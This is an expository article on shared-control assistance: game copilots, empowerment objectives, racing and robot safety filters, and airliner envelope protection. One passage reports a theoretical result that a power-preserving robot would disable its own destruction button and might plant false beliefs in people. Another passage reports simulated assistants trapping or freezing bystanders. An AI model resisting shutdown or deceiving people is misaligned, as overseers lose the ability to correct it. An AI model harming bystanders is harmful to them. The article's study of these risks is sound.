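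This matters because a state that an expert can recover from may be irrecoverable for a beginner. Suppose that, for one landing site, a fast descent is worth 80 points because an expert would brake at the last moment, while the copilot's slower descent is worth 75. The copilot doesn't step in. It checks again at every step, but by the time its command is better for every site, it may be too late for the copilot and a beginner to save the lander together. This might explain some of the crashes with IDA, although the study doesn't break them down by cause. A shield avoids the problem because it can carry out its fallback policy itself.

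### When goals pull in different directions

A rule that requires agreement across goals can only help with what the goals have in common. It can keep a lander upright but can't help the pilot steer to one site rather than another. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) compared IDA with their own method, which estimates the probability of each goal from the user's movements. The method blends in more of an expert's action as one goal becomes clearly more likely, or when obstacles are close.

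Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. They succeeded in 72.1 percent of attempts without help, 92.5 percent with IDA and 98.3 percent with the new method. The gap between the two methods was wider in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a cube in one of three similar bins, with IDA succeeding in 68 percent of attempts and the new method in 86 percent. Farhadi and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous goal and IDA's all-or-nothing switching. These tests favored their method because the possible targets were few and known, which made the intended one easier to guess.

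### Keeping the operator's options open

An assistant can also avoid listing goals altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens next. The formal definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, and S′ is the state it ends in. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference I is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

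If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and someone who can't move has none. If the wind alone determines where a lander ends up, the pilot has no empowerment, however many places it could land.

Du and colleagues first tried the idea on a grid where heavy blocks that a robot could move surrounded a simulated person. A robot that guessed the person's goal from a list of two freed the person every time if the real goal was on the list. The person reached the goal in only 55 percent of trials when it wasn't on the list, and in 50 percent when every square was a possible goal. The guessing robot sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so the robot never corrected its mistake. The empowering robot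 always succeeded, although the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the guessing robot had a short and correct list.

Empowerment takes too long to compute for Lunar Lander, so the researchers used a rough substitute. They simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. They gave the copilot a small bonus for a wide spread, on top of its usual reward for landing. The substitute works only if random disturbances are about equal everywhere. Otherwise, a gusty area can look like one where the pilot has a lot of control.

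Twenty people flew 50 times with this copilot and 50 times with one trained without the bonus. The bonus raised the average success rate from 17 to 33 percent. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for control, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Many said that it steadied the lander but reduced their control over the side engines. These success rates cannot be compared with IDA's, because these copilots were still learning while people played and the controls were different.

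The size of the bonus was critical. When it was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, and sometimes prevented landing. This is expected from the definition, since a lander in the air can reach many more positions than one on the ground. Reaching a goal often means giving up other options, so an assistant that only protects options can obstruct the operator as badly as one that guesses the wrong goal.

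Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, found a way around this for coding assistants. They trained an assistant to complete text only while the next words were predictable and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred it to a standard assistant whose suggestions were capped at a fixed length. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them, though the share was still low (8 percent, compared with 6 percent for the standard assistant).

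### Operators who make mistakes

The standard definition of empowerment assumes that people use their options perfectly, so more options always look at least as good. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead start from how likely a person is to reach each possible goal, given the mistakes that person tends to make. If C is that probability, with a discount for delay, the person's power is

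log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum is over all possible goals. Suppose an operator has two options and picks the intended one 90 percent of the time. Ignoring delays, the operator's power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.70 bits. With ten options and a crowded control panel, the operator picks correctly only 40 percent of the time, and power falls slightly to log₂(10 × 0.4²) = 0.68 bits. Standard empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 3.3.

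In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham show that a robot following the new measure would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because the person would permanently lose its help. An assistant designed to protect an operator's power could therefore refuse one of the operator's most important commands. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham's work is theoretical, and they did not test these predictions on people.

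An assistant that can talk might also change what the operator wants. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this is a problem for any attempt to define helpfulness as increasing people's power to get what they want. Even true information can change a person's goals, and Byrnes knows of no principled way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. The problem is less pressing for a copilot that can only fire the engines.

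### Harm to bystanders

Giving one person more options can take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

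| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| move any box | 31 | 58 |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The two kinds of assistant differed most when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

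The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. There is no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

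IDA's rule could harm bystanders too, because it evaluates actions only against goals the pilot might have. Suppose people are standing near one of the landing sites, and the quickest way there passes dangerously close to them. Unless the expert's score includes a penalty for endangering others, the quick route has the highest value for that site, and the copilot will not intervene.

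## A racing simulator study with 83 drivers

Most of the game copilots learn a score that adds up over a whole flight, so enough good flying can make up for some risk of crashing. An assistant built purely for safety needs a measure in which good performance can't offset even a single failure. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate such a measure for a racing car. They built two safety filters on the same estimates and compared them in tests with human drivers. One filter takes over at the last moment, while the other makes smaller corrections, starting slightly earlier.

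### The smallest margin still to come

The margin g(x) of a state x is the car's distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. A car that is 3 m from the edge and 1.2 m from an opponent has a margin of 1.2 m. The margin is negative if the car has left the track or hit another car, so the failure set is the set of states with g(x) < 0.

The margin describes only the present. A car 3 m from the edge may be driving along it or heading straight off the track. The safety value V(x) looks ahead: it is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

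V(x) = min{g(x), max V(f(x, u))},

where f(x, u) is the state that follows action u, and the maximum is over all actions. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the best next action. The largest possible safe set is every state where V is zero or more, and a state with a negative V is irrecoverable.

To judge a driver's command, the filter needs a value for each action as well as for each state:

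Q(x, u) = min{g(x), V(f(x, u))}.

This is the smallest margin the car will have if it carries out u for one step and then drives as safely as possible. V(x) is the highest Q available.

When the car is 38 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, full braking stops it 13 m short, so V = 13. If it coasts for half a second before braking, it stops 3 m short, so coasting has a Q of 3. Accelerating for half a second has a Q of −1.3, because the car would then need 1.3 m more road to stop than it has.

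### Learning the values without a model of the car

A shield can find its safe set by pruning a finite model, but a racing car has too many continuous variables for that. Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, in the racing simulator *Assetto Corsa*. The program had no equations for the tires, engine or brakes. At each step it received 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tires, the distance to the track's edges in 11 directions, the bends ahead and the nearest opponent's position. It chose a steering, throttle and brake action, saw the new state x′ and its margin g′, and moved its estimate of Q(x, u) towards

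0.008 × g′ + 0.992 × min{g′, Q(x′, u′)},

where u′ is the fallback policy's next action. A second network learned the fallback policy by searching for the actions with the highest Q.

The weights 0.008 and 0.992 make later dangers count less, as if the drive had a 0.8 percent chance of ending at every step. This gives an average horizon of about 125 steps, or roughly four seconds at the study's 30 decisions per second.

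A program that drives well has few emergencies to learn from, and the simulator restarts a crashed car at a standstill, where it is in no danger. The researchers therefore used one program to bring the car up to speed and another to put it in danger, by choosing actions at random or choosing those with the lowest estimated value (Q). In 40 percent of cases the second program held the throttle fully open, because people often miss the point where they should brake. The learning program then took over. Training took more than three weeks, mostly because the simulator runs no faster than real time.

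The equations guarantee safety only if the values are exact. A network approximates these values, so the evidence that these filters work has to come from tests.

### Last resort or early correction

The last-resort filter does not change the driver's actions as long as V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, it applies the fallback policy's action instead of the driver's.

The human-centered filter instead chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

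Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This γ is a setting of the filter and has nothing to do with the discount used in training. At γ = 0.9, an action may use up at most 10 percent of the remaining value in one step. Suppose V = 0.5 and the driver's action is worth 0.30. The last-resort filter allows it, because V is positive. The human-centered filter requires at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it changes the action until it is worth that much. The study used γ = 0.7, which would require 0.35.

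| Value of driver's action (V = 0.5) | Last-resort filter | Human-centered, γ = 0.7 | Human-centered, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | allow | allow | allow |
| 0.40 | allow | allow | raise to 0.45 |
| 0.30 | allow | raise to 0.35 | raise to 0.45 |
| −0.10 | allow | raise to 0.35 | raise to 0.45 |

The last row shows a weakness in the last-resort filter as Oh and colleagues define it. The filter checks the car's state but not the command, so a single command can take the car from a small positive value to a negative one. At 40 m/s, a car travels 1.3 m in one step, which could be enough to put it off the track.

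The human-centered filter has a different drawback. To avoid sudden takeovers, it makes more false interventions, in the strict sense of changing safe actions. An action with a value of 0.30, for example, is safe because the car can still avoid failure afterwards.

Its rule turns V into a control barrier function. This is a function h that is negative throughout the failure set and that, wherever it is not negative, leaves at least one action with

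h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state),

for a chosen α between 0 and 1. If every action obeys this rule, h can shrink towards zero but never go below it, so the system never fails. Engineers can apply the same mathematics to quantities other than distance, such as the operator's workload in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*.

V qualifies as a barrier function because the fallback policy's action always has a Q equal to V, which is at least γV, where γ = 1 − α. The filter therefore always has at least one permitted action. If the values are exact, V protects the entire largest safe set, while most hand-built barrier functions protect only part of it. The filter needs no model of the car because Q already includes the effect of the next step.

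To estimate how much earlier the human-centered filter steps in, suppose a driver coasts towards the edge of the track and each time step reduces the value V by the same amount, c. The filter starts when c exceeds (1 − γ)V, that is, when V falls below c/(1 − γ). The last-resort filter would intervene 1/(1 − γ) steps later. At γ = 0.7 that is 3.3 steps, or a ninth of a second, and at γ = 0.9 it is a third of a second. By this rough estimate, the human-centered filter in the study intervened only slightly earlier than the last-resort filter would have. The main difference is that its first correction is slight and grows only as far as necessary.

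Oh and colleagues chose a setting of 0.7 for the filter after driving with it themselves. They later tested ten settings from 0 to 0.9 with a racing program driving. Higher settings made the driving smoother but changed the program's commands more. The 0.7 setting did best on a score that gave equal weight to changes in the commands and two measures of smoothness, though other weights could favor another setting.

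The filter tries 2,000 points on a straight line between the driver's action and the fallback policy's, and picks the point closest to the driver's that passes the test. It is therefore a form of blending, except that it checks each blend before using it. A wider search was less safe, because the network's errors made some bad actions look good. But because the filter searches only this line, it may change the driver's action more than necessary. If the fallback policy would brake and steer left, a driver who only needs to brake also gets some left steering.

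### Three groups at Silverstone

The 83 volunteers came from the researchers' university and received no payment. Oh and colleagues divided them into three groups, two of 29 and one of 25, with similar average levels of self-reported driving and racing experience. They used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a powerful BMW around a simulated Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. Colored arrowheads on the track showed all three groups the recommended path and when to slow down.

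Each person drove three sessions:

1. Five minutes without assistance.
2. Ten minutes with the last-resort filter, the human-centered filter or no filter, depending on the group.
3. Five minutes without assistance.

Before the second session, the researchers told all the drivers that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect the groups equally. When a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the correction. After each session, drivers rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction on a five-point scale, with one positive and one negative statement for each. The statements for control were "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted".

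The table compares the human-centered filter with the alternatives in the second session. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | less often | – |
| Collisions | – | – |
| All failures | fewer | – |
| Confidence in driving safely | higher | – |
| Sense of control | – | higher |
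| Perceived smoothness | – | higher |
| Satisfaction | higher | higher |

Drivers with the human-centered filter had almost no failures, which is good evidence that the filter keeps drivers on the track. The evidence that it prevents collisions is weaker, because the drop in collisions was not significant. One possible reason is that Oh and colleagues did not train the filter against a hostile opponent. A filter designed to guard against the other car swerving into the driver's car at any moment would never let the driver overtake. Drivers also often tried to pass in unsuitable places and ran off the track before they could hit the other car, which may have hidden some of the danger in unassisted driving.

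Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control in the second session than in the first. That filter also produced jerkier driving than the human-centered one. Both filters used the same value estimates, so most of the difference in jerkiness probably comes from how they intervened.

All the drivers also rated the AI assistant, including those who drove without one and had to imagine it. The human-centered filter scored higher than this imaginary assistant on trustworthiness and competence. Drivers found the last-resort filter less predictable than the imaginary one, but this is weak evidence because the positive and negative statements about predictability may not have measured the same thing. Their reliability score was 0.18, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The reliability score for sense of control was 0.72.

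### More interventions, smaller changes

The human-centered filter changed the driver's input more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 percent of the time versus 19.7 percent), but its changes were smaller on average (0.184 versus 0.305). The size of a change is the distance between the driver's action and the final one. Steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is about 3.5.

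How much this favors the human-centered filter depends on which moments the averages cover. Oh and colleagues describe them as the size of the interventions, which suggests that the averages exclude moments when the filter did nothing. In that case, the human-centered filter's average change over the whole session was 0.303 × 0.184 = 0.056, and the last-resort filter's was 0.197 × 0.305 = 0.060. Drivers would have lost almost as much control in total with the human-centered filter, but through more and gentler corrections.

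But the accompanying distributions include every moment of driving. If the averages do too, the human-centered filter changed the drivers' input by 40 percent less overall, and its average intervention was 0.61, compared with 1.55 for the last-resort filter. This reading fits better with Oh and colleagues' report that the average change per driver was significantly smaller with the human-centered filter. On either reading, the human-centered filter made fewer very large changes.

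### No significant loss is not the same as no loss

Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter "does not compromise human agency" compared with having no filter. They base this on finding no significant difference between the two groups' ratings for sense of control. But the unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating, and a real difference can go undetected if the groups are small.

Suppose the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With groups of this size, two averages would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be significant in a test that compares three groups. If the filter reduced the sense of control by 0.4 points, a study like this would usually miss it. To show that the loss is small, researchers would need to decide beforehand how much is acceptable, such as 0.3 points, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. That would probably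 take more than 100 drivers per group with the same spread of ratings. The same caution applies to the claim that the human-centered filter is at least as safe as the last-resort one.

The questions also combine two kinds of control. A driver who spins off the track without a filter may agree that the vehicle "wasn't doing what I wanted". A filter that prevents the spin gives this driver more control over the car but less control over the pedals and wheel. If these effects cancel out, the rating stays the same even though the driver has lost some control over the pedals and wheel. This loss is certain when measured directly, since the filter changed drivers' commands 30 percent of the time, while unassisted drivers' commands went through unchanged.

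### Other ways to measure agency

Psychologists distinguish between what people say about their control and how they experience it in the moment. In one indirect test, called intentional binding, people estimate the delay between an action and its effect. They tend to judge the delay as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) mentions recent doubts about whether such indirect measures predict how people fare with a system.

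A robot could also estimate an operator's sense of control continuously. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) proposes measuring the angle between the direction the operator commands and the direction the robot moves. If the operator pushes a joystick forward and the arm moves left, the angle is 90 degrees. The angle can be zero even when the robot changes the command a great deal, as when it halves the speed of a fast movement. Reversing a tiny movement changes the command very little but gives an angle of 180 degrees.

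Collier and colleagues tested 24 people who used a joystick to move a robot arm to a can. A program blended their commands with its own, which pointed straight at the can and were weighted from 0 to 100 percent. As the program's weight rose, the arm's path became shorter, but people felt less in control. They also tended to rate their control lower when the angle between their commands and the program's was larger. Some people still rated their control above neutral with a lot of assistance.

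In a second part of the study, people could set the program's weight themselves with a dial. The weight averaged about 50 percent in over half of the trials. This is weak evidence of what people wanted, because the dial started at 50 percent, which may have influenced their choice. In two thirds of the trials, people did not change the setting once they had begun.

The robot arm's program pulled towards a goal all the time, whereas the racing filter intervened only near danger, so the filter may not have reduced people's sense of control as the arm's program did. The robot arm result still shows that people can perform better while feeling less in control, so an improvement in one doesn't establish an improvement in the other.

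### The last session without help

Drivers who get used to a filter may stop learning to drive without one. Oh and colleagues could check for this in the third session, which everyone drove unassisted after ten minutes with or without a filter.

The unassisted group's average final lap got faster each session. Both groups with a filter were fastest in the second session, when they had help, and slower in the third, when they didn't. In the third session they were also slightly slower than the unassisted group. This pattern is consistent with over-reliance on the filter, but none of the differences was significant.

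The filter may have contributed to the drivers' earlier speed, so slower laps after losing assistance do not by themselves show that they learned less. It is more informative to compare them with the unassisted group in the third session, and that gap was small. Lap times are also an indirect measure of safety, although a crash lengthens them by forcing the car to restart from a standstill. Comparing failures in the third session would test more directly whether the drivers had become less safe. The result is consistent with the driving experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, in which heavy help slowed learning, but it is weak evidence on its own.

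Oh and colleagues suggest adding a coaching layer that cues the driver before the filter needs to act, so the driver could correct a mistake while keeping control of the car.

### Early correction and finishing the task

The racing study could not establish whether early correction is safer than waiting, but a later experiment without human operators found a large difference between the two. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot walking forward while an opponent program pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. The opponent had learned which pushes were most likely to make the robot fall. To prepare for such pushes, the new filter evaluates each action by its value under the worst expected push.

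Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100 percent of the time with early correction, 38 percent with a last-resort filter and 16 percent with no filter. The last-resort filter checked the state that would follow the command, so it did not have the same weakness as the last-resort filter in the racing study. In theory, both filters are perfectly safe if the values are exact. But an error in the estimated value has the most effect on a filter that acts only when the value reaches zero, because there is no margin left. The last-resort filter also switched between the walking program and the fallback policy so often that the robot made little progress.

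Even a filter that intervenes early can stop an operator from finishing a task. In Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Winning a Won Game*, a four-legged robot had to jump across a 25 cm gap. In simulation, a filter designed only to avoid failure left the robot with its front legs on the far side and its hind legs on the near side. A filter that also aimed to reach the far side got the robot across but did not land it safely. The researchers solved this by calculating two values, one for staying safely on the far side and another for reaching a state from which that is possible. With this filter, a real robot crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright.

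The new filter needs information about the task, whereas the racing filter needed only the track edges and the opponent's position. If a human were in charge, the designer would again have to guess the operator's goal. A filter designed to get a robot across a gap might interfere with an operator who only wanted to inspect its edge.

### A barrier for a robot arm

Guler and colleagues' system, BarrierIK, applies a control barrier function to a robot arm. The operator specifies where the hand should go, and the system calculates joint angles that will put it there, which is called inverse kinematics. If the operator also has a helper program, the system first blends its commands with the operator's. It then looks for joint angles that follow the blended command as closely as possible while limiting how quickly any part of the arm can approach an obstacle.

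In Guler and colleagues' study, ten people used virtual reality to move three cubes into a basket through a cluttered space. They tried three versions of the arm: one that ignored obstacles, one that weighed a penalty for getting close to obstacles against other aims, and BarrierIK. They tried each version with and without the helper program, for a total of six set-ups.

When asked to rank the set-ups, people were split between preferring the arm that ignored obstacles, with no helper, and preferring BarrierIK with the helper. BarrierIK without the helper had the fewest collisions. Adding the helper to either of the other versions tended to increase collisions, as one would expect if blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one.

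These are suggestive results from a very small study. No two set-ups differed significantly in ratings of workload, control, assistance or safety, and Guler and colleagues call the patterns "indicative trends". The split in preferences is still a reason to be careful with averages. If half the users want no help and half want a lot, a set-up with moderate help might please neither group.

BarrierIK also fell well short of guaranteeing that the arm would avoid collisions. In a separate test without people, the arm followed a fixed path through a shelf-like frame. It averaged 44 collisions when it ignored obstacles, 19 with the penalty and 17 with BarrierIK. Small collisions still occur because the path cut slightly into the frame and the system satisfies its constraint only approximately at each step. Contacts were shorter and shallower with BarrierIK than with the penalty, but the joints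 moved more jerkily.

### Pushing on the hand instead of changing the command

A filter can also use a barrier function to warn the operator and leave the command alone. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, describe a drone whose operator steers with a motorized stylus. The system calculates the safe command closest to the operator's, then pushes the stylus with a force

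F = k × (safe command − operator's command).

The drone still carries out the operator's command. The force may move the operator's hand and so change the command, but an operator who resists it keeps full control. The force is in effect a soft limit, so it lacks the guarantee that a filter could provide by changing the command itself.

The system decides when to push by using h, the drone's distance from an obstacle minus a minimum distance. Because the operator's command sets the drone's acceleration, the rule has to take speed into account:

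acceleration of h ≥ −k₁ × h − k₂ × (rate of change of h).

Suppose the drone is 4 m from a wall, the minimum distance is 1 m, and the drone is approaching at 2 m/s. Then h is 3 and its rate of change is −2. If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 3, the right-hand side is −6 + 6 = 0, so an operator who holds a steady speed feels no force yet. If k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, it is −3 + 4 = 1, so the safe command is to decelerate by at least 1 m/s², and the stylus pushes back. k₁ and k₂ determine how early and how strongly the operator feels the force.

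Few operators could choose these numbers directly, so Zhang and Tron let them edit a recording. After a flight, the operator watches a replay, feels the forces again and makes them stronger or weaker at a few moments. The program fills in the forces between these edits and searches for the values of k₁ and k₂ that best reproduce the edited forces. It can learn separate values for different kinds of obstacle, such as cars and trees.

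In a simulated flight, learning separate values for two kinds of obstacle reduced the average squared mismatch with the operator's preferred forces by a modest 23 percent. Zhang and Tron measured this on the same recording the program had learned from, so it does not show how well the preferences carry over to a new flight. They also flew a real drone past three obstacles. The operator had asked for a stronger force near the first, none near the second and a weaker one near the third, and the new forces followed that pattern.

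Zhang and Tron have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether personalized forces help people fly more safely or only feel more agreeable. The forces operators prefer could even make flying less safe. For example, an operator might turn off the force near an obstacle that seems harmless in the replay, and would then get no warning from the stylus if they misjudged the distance to it on a later flight.

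## Airliners that limit what the pilot can command

Aircraft makers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a pilot should be able to override an airliner's limits. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, stays within fixed limits however hard the pilot pulls, just as the drivers in the racing study could not push through their filters. The Boeing 777, which followed in 1995, resists a command that would exceed a limit but lets the pilot push through, as Zhang and Tron's stylus does.

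Both are fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the elevators, ailerons and other surfaces. The computers can change or block a command before the surfaces move. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft stays controllable and structurally intact. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within that range.

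### What an A320 pilot can and cannot command

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The load factor, which pilots measure in g, is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Too high a load factor can break the aircraft's structure.

The table gives the A320's limits in normal operation. The purposes are those in Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023).

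| Quantity | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | just short of a stall; varies with speed | prevent a stall |
| Load factor | 2.5 g to −1 g, or 2 g to 0 g with the slats out | protect the structure |
| Bank | 67° | prevent very steep turns and rolling upside down |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up (25° at low speed), 15° nose-down | prevent very steep climbs and descents |
| Speed | slightly above 350 knots or Mach 0.82 | prevent control problems and structural damage |

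The pilot steers with a sidestick, which resembles a joystick. Pulling it back commands a load factor rather than an elevator position. In the center it commands 1 g, which holds the flight path, and fully back it commands 2.5 g, the most the pilot can command.

Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot centers the stick at a bank of up to 33°, the aircraft holds that bank. Beyond this soft limit, the pilot must keep holding the stick over to bank further, up to a hard limit of 67°, and the aircraft returns to 33° on release. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 1.2 g at 33° and 2.56 g at 67°, about the maximum load the aircraft permits.

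When the aircraft nears a stall and its angle of attack reaches a threshold called AlphaProt, the stick begins to command the angle of attack directly. Pulling the stick fully back commands a higher angle, AlphaMax, which is still below the stall angle. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the angle returns to AlphaProt. A separate function adds engine thrust if the aircraft gets too slow.

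These limits don't depend on what the pilot is trying to do. They also don't account for terrain, so an A320 can stay within all of them and still fly into a mountain. Some fighter jets, by contrast, have a system that computes its limits from the terrain.

### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

Airbus says its limits are meant to allow "the best aircraft performance and control authority" while reducing the risk of losing control or damaging the aircraft. Makers argue that a hard limit lets pilots do more in an emergency because, as Mitchell Waldrop summarized their view in *Science* in 1989, envelope protection "liberates the pilot from uncertainty". Without a limit, a pilot dodging another aircraft has to pull gently at first, because few airline pilots have ever felt 2.5 g and pulling too hard could stall the wing or break it. An A320 pilot can instead pull the stick straight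 to the stop.

An aircraft in level flight that pulls n g accelerates upwards at (n − 1)g. After three seconds, a pilot who pulled 2.5 g at once would have climbed about 66 m, while one who cautiously pulled 1.5 g would have climbed only about 22 m. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) compares the protection to a car's anti-lock brakes, which let a driver stamp on the pedal without skidding.

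Boeing's design principles make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft. Gregg Bartley, a Boeing engineer who described the 777's controls in an avionics handbook, explained that the system should warn pilots when a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, but should not prevent it. A designer cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may have a good reason to exceed that envelope.

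The 777 warns the pilot through forces on the controls. It has a conventional control column and wheel, with motors that can push back on them. If the pilot banks beyond about 35°, the wheel pushes towards level, and the pilot has to keep pushing against it to hold the bank. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to 30°. Turning the wheel all the way still moves the ailerons all the way. Near a stall, the column becomes unusually heavy, the pilot cannot trim the force away, and the column finally shakes, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft.

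An A320 sidestick has only a spring, so it feels the same at a limit as anywhere else. The pilot can only tell from the instruments or the way the aircraft flies that the computers are holding it back. The two approaches can be combined, since a sidestick could also push back. In 2015, Florian Schmidt-Skipiol and Peter Hecker reported that force feedback on a sidestick helped pilots stay within a safe envelope while leaving them in final control.

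Boeing 777 pilots can go beyond the limits by applying more force to the controls. Airbus pilots can also do this, but only by switching off some of the computers or the sensors that feed them, which takes time and requires knowing which ones.

### When a pilot wants more than the limit allows

The standard example against hard limits is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. The autopilot held altitude while the aircraft slowed and began to roll. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and went into a near-vertical dive. Before the crew recovered at about 10,000 feet, the aircraft reached more than 5 g, twice its design limit, and lost parts of its tail. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented the crew from pulling that hard.

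Would that have been fatal? In an idealized pull-out from a vertical dive, at a constant speed v and a steady load factor n, the height lost is

(v²/g) × ln(n/(n − 1)).

At 250 m/s, the pull-out uses about 4,700 feet at 5 g and 10,700 feet at 2.5 g. The gentler pull-out would therefore have used 6,000 of the 10,000 feet the crew had to spare. The calculation is crude, because the aircraft's speed varied, its peak loads were brief, and its crew were disoriented in cloud. But it suggests that the limit would have cut their margin severely and would not necessarily have killed them.

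Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its computers would have kept it from rolling over. This is a fair answer as long as the protections are working. It also shows why hard limits are difficult to judge from accidents like this one, since the limit that gets in the way of the recovery might have prevented the emergency.

That reply does not cover pilots who want to leave the flight envelope. In 1994, an off-duty flight engineer attacked the crew of FedEx Flight 705, a DC-10, intending to crash it. The injured pilots threw the aircraft into extreme maneuvers to keep him off balance, including a roll and a very fast dive, and landed safely. Nobody can know whether gentler maneuvers would have been enough. The pilots had a reason to give dangerous commands that no designer would have listed, and they would have had no time to look for switches to turn off any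 limits.

US Airways Flight 1549 is a closer test because the aircraft, an A320, had its normal protections active. It lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds in January 2009, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. In the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough for the angle-of-attack protection to act. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this protection let the captain pull the stick fully back with no risk of stalling.

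But the aircraft did not reach the highest angle the protection allows. Another part of the software, which damps slow swings in pitch and speed, weakened the aircraft's response to the captain's pull. The aircraft hit the water while descending at about 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed in certifying the A320 for landing on water. The impact tore open the rear fuselage, but all 155 people survived.

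A slightly higher nose might have softened the impact. A pilot without protection would have had to find that extra angle by feel, close to a stall, with no height to recover. The NTSB also attributed the hard landing partly to the slow approach. It recommended that airlines teach Airbus pilots how the protection can change the aircraft's response in pitch. The episode supports both makers to some degree, because the limit prevented a stall but the software withheld some performance that the captain was asking for.

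### The same pull under different rules

The captain of Flight 1549 could safely pull the stick all the way back because his aircraft was in what Airbus calls normal law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the aircraft. According to Airbus, the protections survive any single failure, but some combinations of failures switch the aircraft to alternate law, which keeps only some protections, or to direct law, which keeps none. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly.

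The computers drop the protections because they depend on sensors. If airspeed measurements disagree and the computers cannot identify the correct one, a limit based on them could do harm. However, the pilots then lose the protections, and usually the autopilot, when they are also short of reliable information.

Five months after the Hudson landing, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The measured speeds disagreed for a short time, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to alternate law, a control mode without stall protection. The crew pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recognize the stall. All 228 people on board died. In normal law, the computers would have prevented the same pull from stalling the aircraft. Pilots therefore need to know which law is in force, and the crew had to work this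 out while alarms sounded and the speed readings were unreliable.

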